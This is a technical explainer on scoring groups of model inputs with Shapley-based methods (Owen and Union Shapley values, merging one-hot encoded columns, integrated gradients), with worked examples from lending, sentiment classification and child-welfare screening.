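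### Owen values: scores for the members that add up to the group's value

The Owen value gives every input a score, and the scores in each group add up to the group's merged value. Game theorists developed it for players who form unions before bargaining starts. Like the Shapley value, it averages an input's contributions over random orders, but it uses only orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another. These orders are generated by shuffling the groups and then shuffling the members within each group.

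In the three-unit game with groups {1,2} and {3}, this rules out the two orders in which unit 3 arrives between units 1 and 2. Four orders remain:

| Order | Unit 1 adds | Unit 2 adds | Unit 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 3.75 | 4.75 | 8.5 |

Units 1 and 2 now add up to 8.5, the merged value of the pair, and all three add up to 17. (Their scores happen to equal their Banzhaf values in this game, but unit 3's does not.)

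For a unit i in a group of s members, with m groups in total, the formula is

Owᵢ = Σ Σ [ r!(m − r − 1)!/m! ] · [ t!(s − t − 1)!/s! ] · [ v(Q ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ T) ]

The outer sum runs over sets of r other groups, with Q standing for all the units in them. The inner sum runs over sets T of t units from i's own group. Other groups are therefore always wholly present or wholly absent, and only i's own group can be partly present. This reduces the number of terms without any assumption about the model or the data. With 50 inputs in five groups of ten, each Owen value has 2⁴ × 2⁹ = 8,192 terms, compared with 2⁴⁹ for an ordinary Shapley value.

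An interaction term splits equally among the groups it involves, and each group's share splits equally among its members in the term. In the earlier interaction between A, stored as nine columns, and B, stored as one, B gets half instead of a tenth, and each of A's columns gets an eighteenth.

A drawback of the Owen value is that its scores depend on the grouping, even where the model treats inputs alike. The earlier interaction worth 12 among units 1, 3 and 4 gave each of them a Shapley value of 4. With groups {1,2} and {3,4}, their Owen values are 6, 3 and 3, because each group gets half of the 12 and unit 1 is the only member of its group in the interaction. A reader who compares inputs across groups without knowing this may conclude that unit 1 matters twice as much as unit 3.

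Kępczyński and Skibski point out that the merged value of one group among individual players equals the group's total Owen value when each of the other units forms its own group.

### The Union Shapley value: scoring a group by its removal

In Kępczyński and Skibski's example, A works with B and C works with D, and each partnership produces one unit. Losing {A,C} removes twice as much output as losing {A,B}, but the two pairs have the same merged value. Their Union Shapley values differ.

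A game's potential is a single number found by dividing each interaction term by the number of units in it and adding the results. A group's Union Shapley value is how much the potential falls when the group is removed. With both partnerships in place, the potential is ½ + ½ = 1. It falls to ½ without A and B, and to 0 without A and C, so {A,B} scores ½ and {A,C} scores 1.

In the three-unit game, the potential is 2 + 3 + 5 + 2/2 + 2/2 + 3/3 = 13. Without units 1 and 2 it is 5, so the pair's value is 13 − 5 = 8. Adding the two units' Shapley values gives 4 + 5 = 9, which includes a share of 1 from the three-way interaction for each unit. The union value includes that share only once, so it is 9 − 1 = 8.

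Kępczyński and Skibski prove that no other group score both equals the Shapley value for single units and comes from a potential in this way. They also prove uniqueness from a different property, balanced contributions, which means that removing one group changes a second group's score by as much as removing the second changes the first's.

The plain removal effect takes only two evaluations of v, but it can miss a group's contribution when a duplicate remains. Under the conditional value function, the effect of removing two of the three exact copies was 0. The Union Shapley value of that pair is 5/6, because it also averages over sets in which the third copy is missing.

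The union value is less suitable for dividing up an output. Player A alone scores ½, the same as {A,B}, because removing A already ends the partnership, so also removing B does no further damage. This makes sense as a measure of damage, but {A,B} and {C,D} together score 1 when the total output is 2. In the three-unit game, {1,2} and {3} score 8 + 8 = 16 instead of 17. The method also doesn't reduce the number of players, so exact computation still involves exponentially many sets of inputs. In 2025, Kępczyński and Skibski left faster algorithms and tests on real models to future work.

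### Choosing the groups

The usefulness of group scores depends on how the inputs are grouped. Jullum and colleagues describe two ways to form groups. The first is by meaning, so a model that predicts purchases might have groups for the customer's details, past purchases, the time of day and week, and the price. The second is by statistical dependence, which puts inputs that carry similar information together. Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard and suggest that explaining the same prediction with several groupings may be informative.

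Grouping by meaning gives names that people can read. It also makes sense when many inputs are built from a few data sources, since the sources are natural groups. Dependence-based groups can be harder to name, but they solve a different problem, which is that near-copies of an input share its credit under the conditional value function. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, note that informative inputs can fall to the bottom of a ranking as a result, while less useful independent inputs rise.

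Dependent inputs are usually found by clustering, but ordinary correlation can miss many dependencies. Miroshnikov and colleagues use the maximal information coefficient instead. For each pair of inputs, they lay a grid over the scatter plot and measure the mutual information between a point's column and its row, which is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They divide this by the logarithm of the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller, and the coefficient is the highest result over all grids. It lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 only if the inputs are independent. Their algorithm uses 1 minus the coefficient as the distance between two inputs and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance. Cutting the resulting tree at some threshold gives the groups.

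They compare the two measures on seven simulated variables. Variable 0 is a random number, and variables 1 to 3 are noisy versions of its square, its sine and half its value. Variable 4 is independent of everything else. Variables 5 and 6 are the coordinates of a noisy point on a circle. With a distance threshold of 0.7, the maximal information coefficient recovers the groups {0,1,2,3}, {4} and {5,6}. Correlation with the same threshold joins only variables 0 and 3, the one pair with a linear relationship.

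### Why independent groups give stable scores

The case for dependence-based groups goes beyond readability. Two models can make almost the same predictions on real data and still have very different marginal Shapley values. Miroshnikov and colleagues give a family of models as an example:

f = (1 + α)x₁ + (1 − α)x₂ + x₃

All the inputs average zero, and x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal in the data, so changing α hardly affects any prediction. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are both about 1. Their marginal scores are about 1 and 1 when α = 0, but about 2 and 0 when α = 1. Retraining could move the model from one version to the other, which is awkward for a lender that has to give rejected applicants reasons. For any α, the conditional scores stay close to 1 and 1, and the pair's total is about 2 under both value functions.

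Miroshnikov and colleagues generalize this by measuring the difference between two models as the root-mean-square difference between their predictions on the data distribution. For conditional Shapley values, the scores taken together can't differ by more than the models do. Marginal values have no such limit under certain kinds of strong dependence between inputs, and two models that agree on all real data can have different scores. This is because marginal averages evaluate a model on combinations of inputs that never occur in the data, where the two models may disagree.

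If the groups are independent of each other, the marginal merged scores are as stable as the conditional ones. To score groups as players, an analyst evaluates v only on unions of whole groups. Knowing some of the groups doesn't change the distribution of the rest, so the conditional and marginal averages are identical, and so are the two versions of each merged score. This holds for any interactions in the model, inside groups or between them.

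Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that, when groups are independent, the marginal and conditional sums of Shapley values agree if the model is also additive across groups. They show that the sums can differ if the model multiplies inputs from different groups. In the earlier model, which multiplied a copied input by an independent one, the two copies' conditional scores add up to ⅓, but their marginal scores add up to ½. The merged value is ½ in both versions. Owen values also avoid this discrepancy because their group totals always equal the merged values.

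Real groups are rarely independent. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that the agreement holds approximately when the dependence between groups is weak, so a good clustering should help even if it isn't perfect. A more serious problem is that a stable group score can hide an important difference. Suppose x₁ is an applicant's income and x₂ is a close proxy for income that the law forbids lenders to use. A model that relies on x₁ and a model that relies on x₂ get the same score for the pair, and only the separate marginal scores show which model uses the forbidden input.

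### Does the model treat the group as a unit?

An analyst can group any inputs, whether or not the model combines them. In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025) try to measure whether a set of inputs forms a natural unit for a particular model. The words "raining cats and dogs" seem to form one, since the phrase has a meaning that its words don't have separately.

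They start from interaction terms but use two kinds. An AND interaction contributes only when all its units are present, like the terms used so far. An OR interaction contributes when at least one of them is present. In a review that says a film is "boring and disappointing", either word may be enough to make the sentiment negative. Zheng and colleagues prove that Shapley values split both kinds equally among their units. Writing I(T) for the total AND and OR effect on a set T, they define the score of a coalition S as

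C(S) = Σ (|S| / |T|) · I(T), over all sets T that contain the whole of S

Suppose a language model processes "raining cats and dogs" as five pieces, "rain", "-ing", "cats", "and" and "dogs", and has an AND interaction among all five. The coalition {"rain", "-ing"} gets two fifths of that interaction's value. An interaction between only "rain" and "cats" adds nothing to the coalition's score, because the interaction doesn't include "-ing".

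Three measures then compare the interactions that include the whole coalition with those that include only part of it:

- R(i) takes one member's Shapley value, separates the part that comes from interactions containing the whole coalition, and divides the size of that part by the combined size of both parts.
- R′(i) is similar, but it adds up the absolute sizes of the interactions, so positive and negative ones can't cancel.
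- Q(S) does the same for the coalition as a whole. It is the share of the members' total interaction strength that comes from interactions containing all of them.

Each measure runs from 0 to 1. If we treat all the terms in the three-unit game as AND interactions, the only nonzero term that contains both unit 1 and unit 2 is the three-way term. The pair gets 2 of that term's 3 points, so C is 2. The summed score is 9, and Q is 2/9, or about 0.22. R is 1/4 for unit 1 and 1/5 for unit 2.

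### What the coalition score measures

Zheng and colleagues present their work as an explanation of why a group's score can differ from the sum of its members' scores. They put the difference down to interactions that contain some of the group's members but not all. This is true of their own score, but it doesn't hold for the merged-group value. The table gives four scores for the pair {1,2} in four simple models, at an input where every variable is 1 and the reference is 0, again with AND interactions only:

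| Model | Summed | Merged | Union | Coalition score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| x₁·x₃ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₁·x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x₁·x₂·x₃ | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In the additive model, adding up Shapley values is exactly right. The pair contributes 2 on any reasonable definition, yet C is 0, as it would be for every group of two or more inputs. In the three-way product, C equals the sum, so there is no conflict by Zheng and colleagues' test, but the merged value is lower than the sum by 1/6, as the gap formula predicts. A high or low Q therefore doesn't show whether the members' scores add up to the merged value, which is a separate question from whether the model treats the group as a unit.

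Kępczyński and Skibski distinguish scores that measure a group's value from scores that measure its synergy, meaning what its members achieve only by being together. Adding an irrelevant unit to a group leaves its value unchanged but reduces its synergy to zero. One of their synergy scores gives a group S the fraction |S|/|T| of each interaction T that contains it, which is the formula for C without the OR interactions. Zheng and colleagues prove that C also falls to zero when an irrelevant unit is added. This is inconvenient for text, because if "the" has no effect on a model's output, adding it to a high-scoring phrase gives a phrase with a score of 0.

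OR interactions cause a further difficulty, because they allow more than one description of the same v. Suppose "good" and "fun" each add 1 to a sentiment score and together add 2. We can say that each word contributes 1 by itself, or that the model adds 1 if at least one of the words is present and 1 more if both are. The two descriptions agree for every subset of the words, but the pair has C = 0 and Q = 0 under the first, and C = 2 and Q = 1 under the second.

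Zheng and colleagues choose between descriptions by minimizing the total absolute size of all interactions. Here that total is 2 for both descriptions, so minimizing it doesn't favor either one. The same tie arises whenever two inputs have separate effects with the same sign. The claim that an additive model gives every group a score of 0 therefore holds only if the fitting method selects the simpler description.

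### The evidence from toy functions and text

Zheng and colleagues tested the measures on 20 artificial functions, each a weighted sum of products of inputs. They trained a neural network on each one, so they knew which interactions it ought to have learned. The average results were close to what the definitions predict:

| Coalition | R | R′ | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every interaction it touches contains all of it | 0.944 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
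| Some contain all of it, others only part | 0.471 | 0.608 | 0.590 |
| Every interaction it touches contains only part of it | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

On these functions, at least, the fitting method seems to have found roughly the intended interactions despite the possible ties.

For text, they fine-tuned two language models, BERT-large and LLaMA, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They selected ten words in each sentence as the units, presumably because the method needs the model's output for every subset, and ten words already have 1,024 subsets. They then compared phrases that people would see as natural units with arbitrary ones.

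They report two sentences in detail. One praises the "mesmerizing performances" of the leads. Q for this phrase was 0.743 in BERT-large and 0.746 in LLaMA, and R and R′ for the two words were between 0.61 and 0.74. The other describes a film as "easily rivaling blair witch". The chosen coalition was "rivaling blair", which splits the film title. Its Q in BERT-large was 0.425. R was 0.145 for "rivaling" and 0.250 for "blair", while R′ was 0.391 and 0.466. The lower values of R suggest that the interactions containing both words partly cancelled each other out.

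The difference is in the expected direction, but two phrases are very little evidence. They come from different sentences and differ in more than whether they form a unit, since "mesmerizing" is a strong sentiment word and neither "rivaling" nor "blair" is. A Q of 0.425 also isn't especially low. It is closer to the 0.590 for toy coalitions that sometimes act as a unit than to the 0.013 for those that never do. A better test would compare the distribution of Q over many natural phrases with that of arbitrary word pairs from the same sentences.

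Zheng and colleagues also applied the coalition score to KataGo, a program that plays Go. Professional players picked ten stones on a board, five of each colour, and the rest of the position stayed fixed. The candidate coalitions were either classic shapes that the players marked or the sets with the strongest interactions in KataGo's evaluation. Human intuition is a weaker check here than for text, because KataGo plays better than people do and may combine stones in ways they don't recognise.

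## From encoded columns back to the original features

Tabular data often has obvious units, unlike the words in a review or the stones on a Go board, because many of a model's columns come from one known feature. A model can't multiply the word "married" by a coefficient, so a preprocessing step first turns each row of the original data into numbers.

One-hot encoding gives each category its own column, which holds 1 if the row belongs to that category and 0 otherwise. A feature with categories a, b and c becomes three columns, Za, Zb and Zc, and exactly one of them is 1 in each row. Dummy encoding leaves out one of these columns, because the others already determine the category. If c has no column, a row in category c has 0 in both Za and Zb. Binning divides a numeric feature such as age into ranges and gives each range a column.

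Encoding quickly increases the number of columns. In a worked example with US census data from Seldon, the company that develops the open-source explanation library Alibi, 12 features become 49 columns, including ten for country.

Some transformations, such as standardizing, only rescale a column. Others combine several columns. For example, a lender may give the model the ratio of an applicant's debt to their income, and principal component analysis replaces the inputs with weighted sums of them.

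| Transformation | Original features behind each column | Columns from each original feature |
|---|---|---|
| Standardizing, taking a logarithm | one | one |
| One-hot encoding, dummy encoding, binning | one | usually several |
| Ratio of two features | two | one |
| Principal components | many | many |

Someone who asks what marital status contributed to a prediction wants one score for the feature. If every column comes from a single feature, the columns can be grouped by feature. A column that holds the ratio of two features doesn't fit into a single group, because it comes from both.

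### Adding up the encoded columns

Analysts commonly add the columns' scores. The R package shapviz does this with the function `collapse_shap`. The analyst lists which columns belong to each feature, and the function adds their SHAP values row by row. In the function's documentation, the example columns for low, middle and high age have scores of 0.2, 0 and 1 in the first row, so age gets 1.2.

Such a sum can depend on something that never affects a real prediction. Suppose a model has a numeric input X and a feature Z with two categories, a and b, which one-hot encoding turns into Za and Zb. Compare two versions of the model:

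- Model 1: X · Za
- Model 2: X · Za · (1 − Zb)

In a real row, Za and Zb are never both 1, so whenever Za is 1, the extra factor (1 − Zb) is also 1. The two models therefore give the same output on every row that can occur, so we can't distinguish them with a test set.

Now explain the output at X = 1, Z = a, using X = 0, Z = b as the reference. The output is 1 and the baseline is 0. With three columns, there are eight hybrid rows:

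| Columns with actual values | X, Za, Zb | Possible row? | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 1 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| X | 1, 0, 1 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Za | 0, 1, 1 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Zb | 0, 0, 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| X, Za | 1, 1, 1 | no | 1 | 0 |
| X, Zb | 1, 0, 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Za, Zb | 0, 1, 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| all | 1, 1, 0 | yes | 1 | 1 |

The models differ only in the row where Z is both a and b. In Model 1, X and Za are enough to produce the output, so each gets ½, Zb gets 0, and the summed score for Z is ½. Model 2 needs all three columns, so each gets ⅓ and the summed score for Z is ⅔. If Za and Zb are instead treated as one block, they switch together, so only the four possible rows remain and Z gets ½ in both models.

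Training data contain no impossible rows, so a model's behaviour on them depends on how it happened to be built. A decision tree that tests Za alone acts like Model 1, and a tree that tests Zb first and then Za acts like Model 2.

The accident can even change the sign of a score. If we multiply both models by 12 and then subtract 7 · Za, the output at the same point is 5. The summed score for Z is then 6 − 7 = −1 in the first model and 8 − 7 = +1 in the second. When Z is treated as a single block, its score is −1 in both models.

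The conditional value function fills in missing columns with values that fit the known ones, so it never evaluates an impossible row. The two models therefore have identical scores, but the sum still depends on the encoding. Let X and Z be independent, with X equally likely to be 0 or 1 and Z equally likely to be a or b. The average output is ¼, which leaves ¾ to explain. Dummy encoding, which uses only the column Za, gives X and Z ⅜ each. One-hot encoding adds a second column with the same information, which lowers the summed score for Z to ⅓ and raises the score for X to 5/12.

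### Scores that don't depend on the encoding

In *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022) start from the principle that a feature's score shouldn't depend on its encoding. They prove two results for the conditional value function.

The result for numeric features covers any smooth, reversible transformation of a single feature, such as a change from metres to feet. The Shapley values stay the same if the only change to the model is that it first undoes the transformation. Retraining on transformed data usually produces a different model, so the values can change.

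For categorical features, they prove that all the encoded columns, treated as one block, get the same Shapley value as the original category. Knowing every column is the same as knowing the category, so all the conditional averages match. The proof also covers the other features. In the example above, X gets its correct score of ⅜ only if Z's columns form a block, so how the analyst handled Z matters even to a reader who cares only about X.

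Binning isn't reversible, because a range doesn't preserve the exact number, so the invariance applies only to a model that uses the binned feature. This matters to Amoukou and colleagues because one of their estimators cuts every numeric feature into ten bins and scores each feature's bins together. They cite results for random forests on 11 public datasets, where using ten bins reduced accuracy only slightly. On a spam dataset, one minus the area under the ROC curve, an error measure, rose from 0.01 to 0.02 with ten bins and to 0.14 with two.

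Amoukou and colleagues compared summing with merging on a model with three numeric inputs and one three-category feature. The model multiplies the numeric inputs by a different set of coefficients in each category. At one test point, the summed score for the category changed sign between one-hot and dummy encoding. They report that the sign is often wrong compared with the score from the unencoded model, and the numeric inputs' scores also changed noticeably.

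They then took 1,000 new observations, divided each feature's error by the size of its correct score, and added up the results. They describe the differences as "huge" for almost all observations, and dummy encoding did much worse than one-hot encoding. Dividing by the correct score makes this measure hard to interpret, because a small error looks very large when the correct score is close to zero. The sign changes are more convincing evidence of a practical problem.

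The experiment also depends heavily on the conditional value function. The model can be written as a sum of products, each with one numeric input and at most one category column, so under the marginal value function it has no interaction terms on three or more columns, and the summed scores would be exactly right.

In an earlier version of the work, *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021) trained a random forest on census data with four categorical features: marital status, type of employer, race and education. For one person, education looked important when they added the columns' scores and unimportant when they treated the columns as a block. The ranking of the four features differed between the two methods for 10% of 5,000 randomly chosen people.

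They computed these scores with the original form of TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree models. When a column is missing, this algorithm follows both branches at each split on that column and weights them by the training data. In *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) built two trees that compute the same function and found that the algorithm ranks their features differently for part of the data. Its scores can therefore depend on a tree's layout even when they are not summed.

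Filom and colleagues work at Discover Financial Services, a US lender. Feature rankings have legal consequences there because US lenders have to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. Filom and colleagues call it "a common misconception" that adding the Shapley values of a feature's encoded columns recovers the score of the original feature. They prove that adding the columns' Owen values does recover it under the marginal value function, if each feature's columns form one group.

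In the two-model example, the Owen values of Za and Zb are ½ and 0 in Model 1, and ¼ and ¼ in Model 2. The total is ½ in both, as it should be. But the split between the columns still depends on the impossible row, so an analyst should show only the total.

### In defence of the sum

The Alibi library once offered three ways to score a categorical feature. The user could give the explainer the original features and let it encode them each time it called the model, tell it to treat the encoded columns as a group, or let it score the columns separately and add the results. In *KernelShap redundant/incorrect API for OHE of the categorical features*, an issue in Alibi's public tracker, a developer calls the last option "not correct" and suggests removing it. The developer guesses that it was a heuristic borrowed from TreeSHAP, which can't use the other two.

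Seldon's worked example, by contrast, claims in its introduction that all three methods give the same results, but its code compares only the first two. For 26 people, both methods ranked a logistic regression's 12 features in the same order and gave them very similar scores. Seldon attributes the small differences to the order of the features in the background data, which slightly changed the dataset generated for each calculation. Summing would probably have come close too, since logistic regression adds up its columns before converting the total into a probability. So the claim may be true of this model, but it doesn't carry over to models with interactions.

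The best argument for summing is that it lets people use TreeSHAP, which is fast, with categorical features. Amoukou and colleagues describe it as the only way to do so. On 1,000 rows of census data, TreeSHAP took 3.3 seconds, compared with 64 seconds for their own estimator. That difference hardly matters for a single report, but it does for a system that explains millions of decisions.

The limitation is more in the software than in the mathematics. Filom and colleagues point out that a single tree usually splits on only some of the features, and that the other features get zero attribution from that tree under the marginal value function. An exact calculation can therefore handle one tree at a time, with few players in each. They derive an explicit formula for the symmetric trees of the CatBoost library and extend it to Owen values.

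Under the marginal value function, summing is also exact for many models, including linear models and explainable boosting machines. The trees in explainable boosting machines use at most two inputs each, like the depth-two boosted trees discussed earlier.

When the sum isn't exact, one-hot encoding still limits the error. With a single reference row, at most two of a feature's columns can matter, the one for the actual category and the one for the reference category, because all the others are 0 in both rows. An interaction term can then include at most two columns of any feature, so by the gap formula the summed and merged scores differ by at most a sixth of each term. The same limit holds for the marginal value function, which averages over many reference rows, but not for the conditional value function, where every column can carry information about the category.

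A sixth of each term can still be a large error if large positive and negative terms cancel in the output. In the example with the sign change, an interaction of 12 produced an error of 2 in a score that should have been −1.

Dummy encoding can remove the problem if the reference row has the omitted category for every categorical feature. Each feature then has at most one column that differs between the reference row and the row being explained. That column's Shapley value is the feature's score, so no summing is needed.

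### Ratios, principal components and preprocessing inside the model

Summing and merging both fail when one column comes from several features. Suppose a lender's risk score is 100 times the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, minus half a point for every 1,000 of income. An applicant has a debt of 30,000 and an income of 60,000, and the reference applicant has a debt of 20,000 and an income of 80,000. Their risk scores are 20 and −15, which leaves a difference of 35 points to explain.

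The model has two columns, income and the ratio of debt to income, with no interactions between them. The ratio rose from 0.25 to 0.5, so it gets 25 points, and the income column gets 10. Counting the ratio's points fully towards both debt and income would give debt 25 points and income 35, for a total of 60 instead of 35. Splitting them equally keeps the total at 35, but nothing in the model justifies equal shares.

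A better method is to treat the preprocessing and the model as a single function. If T turns an original row into columns and f is the model, the function to explain is g(row) = f(T(row)). The players are now the original features. For each set of them, the method builds a hybrid row from the original data, calculates the ratio from that row, and runs the model:

| Actual values used | Debt | Income | Ratio | Risk score |
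|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 20,000 | 80,000 | 0.25 | −15 |
| debt | 30,000 | 80,000 | 0.375 | −2.5 |
| income | 20,000 | 60,000 | 0.333 | 3.3 |
| both | 30,000 | 60,000 | 0.5 | 20 |

Debt adds 12.5 points if it comes first and 16.7 if it comes second, for an average of 14.6. Income gets the remaining 20.4. The income column had the lower of the two column scores, but income is the more important original feature because it also affects the ratio.

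The same approach handles principal components. Suppose a model returns a single component, x₁ − x₂, and both inputs are 1 higher than in the reference row. The component hasn't changed, so its score is 0. If the preprocessing is treated as part of the model, x₁ gets +1 and x₂ gets −1. Dividing the component's score of 0 proportionally between the inputs could not produce these scores.

One-hot columns need no special treatment either, since the encoder always produces a valid set. In the two-model example, Model 1 and Model 2 become the same function of X and Z, and Z gets ½. When each column comes from a single original feature, as here, the method gives the same scores as grouping the columns.

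If preprocessing is included in the model, the combined function is no longer a set of trees, so an analyst generally has to replace TreeSHAP with a slower method that only needs to call the model. Some unrealistic rows also remain possible. If the original data contain both age and years of work experience, the marginal value function can still combine a 20-year-old's age with 30 years of experience.

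It can sometimes be better to combine the original features as well. Many borrowers know what a debt-to-income ratio is, and a lender may have a rule about the ratio itself. For these borrowers, "your ratio is too high" could be a better explanation than separate scores for debt and income.

### What makes a feature readable

For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county to study what people want from such explanations. These screeners decide which reports of suspected child abuse to investigate, spending five to ten minutes on each case. The county was introducing a Lasso regression with 461 inputs that predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. The screeners receive its prediction as a risk score from 1 to 20.

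In a trial with past cases, the screeners had only the score, and they tended to disregard it when it conflicted with their own judgement. When interviewed afterwards, one team said, "[We] wish we knew how we got to the score". The screeners interviewed wanted to know why the model made a prediction and how much each factor mattered. Some also wanted to know what could be changed to reduce a child's risk, but the model couldn't be used to answer that because it doesn't represent causes.

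Zytek and colleagues then built a tool, also called Sibyl, that lists each factor's SHAP value next to its value for the child. They tested it with 13 screeners and 12 data or social scientists. The screeners rated the list helpful in 91.8% of their 73 case analyses, while no other display exceeded 20.5%. These ratings don't measure whether the screeners made better decisions.

Participants complained mostly about the features. One wanted to see only the "material" factors, so the tool now shows ten by default. The model had a numeric column for the child's age and a separate yes-or-no column for each age range, so an age range could have a large score while the numeric column had almost none. Participants also couldn't tell whether changing one of these columns would update the others. Zytek and colleagues responded by combining related columns into categorical factors. Because the model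 is linear, adding the columns' marginal scores gives the exact score for age, at least before the conversion to a 1–20 scale.

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, draw on this project and four others to describe what makes a feature useful in an explanation. They found 106 papers in major venues since 2015 that mentioned interpretable features. Only 30 of them offered any definition or measure, and just one had measured interpretability in a user study. Their own taxonomy includes these properties:

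| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | uses no codes that the reader doesn't know | "Mother is missing date of birth", not "M_miss_DOB" |
| Human-worded | uses the reader's natural wording | "gender: male", not "gender is male: true" |
| Understandable | refers to something the reader can reason about | age, but perhaps not the logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | seems related to the prediction | horsepower, for a car's top speed |
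| Abstract concept | combines several measurements into a familiar idea | participation in an online course |
| Trackable | can be traced back to the raw data | average heart rate, shown with the readings |
| Simulatable | could be recalculated by the reader | total miles travelled per year |

A single feature rarely needs all of these properties. The taxonomy comes from experience in five fields, not from experiments that varied one property at a time, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a ranking of their importance.

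Some of the screeners' requests were about wording, such as preferring "the child has no siblings" to "the child has siblings: false". They also relied on age ranges that matched stages of development, such as infant and toddler. Rewording and regrouping couldn't solve every problem, however, because a readable feature could still seem meaningless. One expert saw that two parents' missing dates of birth significantly lowered a child's risk score and couldn't imagine why that would be protective.

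Other users needed more detail than a single score for a large group of features could give. Zytek and colleagues worked with six clinicians on predicting complications after heart surgery, and found that a patient's original pulse signal was often more useful to them than its average. Security analysts needed the log entries behind a warning because they had to check which internet domains a computer had contacted.

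Combining features for display can also hide why scores differ. Zytek and colleagues suggest adding a child's physical, sexual and emotional abuse referrals into one total to reduce the amount of information on the screen. But if the model gives each type a different weight, two children with four referrals each can get very different scores for "total referrals: 4". Both scores may be correct, but the label doesn't show the mix of referral types that explains the difference.

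Broader categories need similar care. In a forest dataset that Zytek and colleagues discuss, each soil type belongs to one of eight geological zones, and the zone may be easier to understand. The analyst should merge all the soil columns into one score and use the zone as its label. Giving each zone its own score by merging only the columns of its soil types can bring back the impossible rows, because switching one zone's columns without the others can create a patch of forest with two soil types or none.

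## Why integrated gradients can be summed over any group

Storing the same information in more columns can change the total of a feature's Shapley values. The total of its integrated gradients stays the same when an input is split into parts that the model adds together. Integrated gradients are computed by moving all the inputs gradually and simultaneously from the baseline to their actual values, so no outside input can be introduced between two members of a group.

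### The formula and its total

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of input i, for a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α rises from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when only input i changes. The integral averages this rate over the line, and the factor in front, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is the change in input i from the baseline.

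Completeness takes two lines to prove. Write h(α) for the model's output at the point α of the way along the line. Then

- h′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂F/∂xᵢ, by the chain rule
- F(x) − F(x′) = h(1) − h(0) = ∫₀¹ h′(α) dα = Σ IGᵢ

Sundararajan and colleagues add up scores over groups in their applications. One of their networks predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, such as a protein. For one molecule, they report that bonded pairs of atoms contribute 46% of the prediction score, and all other pairs contribute −3%.

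### Why regrouping changes nothing

The summed score of a group G is

IG(G) = ∫₀¹ Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂F/∂xᵢ dα, with the sum over the members of G

The sum of a group's integrated gradients is a line integral of its members' gradients. It adds up the changes in the output caused by the members' movement along the path. The sum doesn't depend on how an analyst groups the other inputs. Merged Shapley values lack this property, since merging units 3 and 4 can change the value of {1,2}.

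The sum also stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates inside the group. For example, if F = x₁·x₂·y at x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1, y = 1, with a baseline of zero, each input gets a score of 1, so {x₁, x₂} gets 2. If we instead describe the pair by its sum s = 4 and its difference d = 2, the model becomes (s² − d²)·y/4. The scores are then 8/3 for s and −2/3 for d, which still add up to 2. This works because a linear change maps the straight path to a straight path, and the changes in the gradients and distances cancel in the group's sum. For the same reason, a word's total doesn't depend on which axes describe its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in a language model.

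### One input split into two

Suppose a model computes F = u²y, and we explain its output at (1, 1) with (0, 0) as the baseline. At the point α along the path, both inputs equal α, so

- u gets ∫₀¹ 2α·α dα = 2/3
- y gets ∫₀¹ α² dα = 1/3

Suppose u is instead stored as two inputs, a and b, each equal to ½. The model adds them first and computes (a + b)²·y. The gradient for a is the same as it was for u, but a changes by only half as much, so its attribution is 1/3. The attribution for b is also 1/3, so the two still add up to 2/3.

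We compute Shapley values with zero as the reference for missing inputs. Before the split, the output is 0 unless both inputs are present, so u and y get ½ each. After the split, the output is (½)² = ¼ when only y and one half of u are present. The interaction terms are therefore ¼ for {a, y}, ¼ for {b, y} and ½ for all three. Inputs a and b each get ⅛ + ⅙ = 7/24.

| | Total for u | y |
|---|---|---|
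| Integrated gradients, before the split | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Integrated gradients, after the split | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley values, before the split | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley values, after the split | 7/12 | 5/12 |

The extra 1/12 is the gap from the earlier formula, equal to one sixth of the three-way term. The gap depends on how u is divided. If the parts are 0.9 and 0.1, their Shapley values add up to 0.53, while their integrated gradients still add up to 2/3.

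With n equal parts, the Shapley total for u is (4n − 1)/(6n). This is 0.65 for ten parts and 0.665 for a hundred, and it approaches the integrated gradients value of 2/3 as n grows. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) generalizes this result. If every input moves from its baseline in many small steps, with the steps of all inputs randomly ordered, the average attribution approaches the straight-line one under basic regularity conditions.

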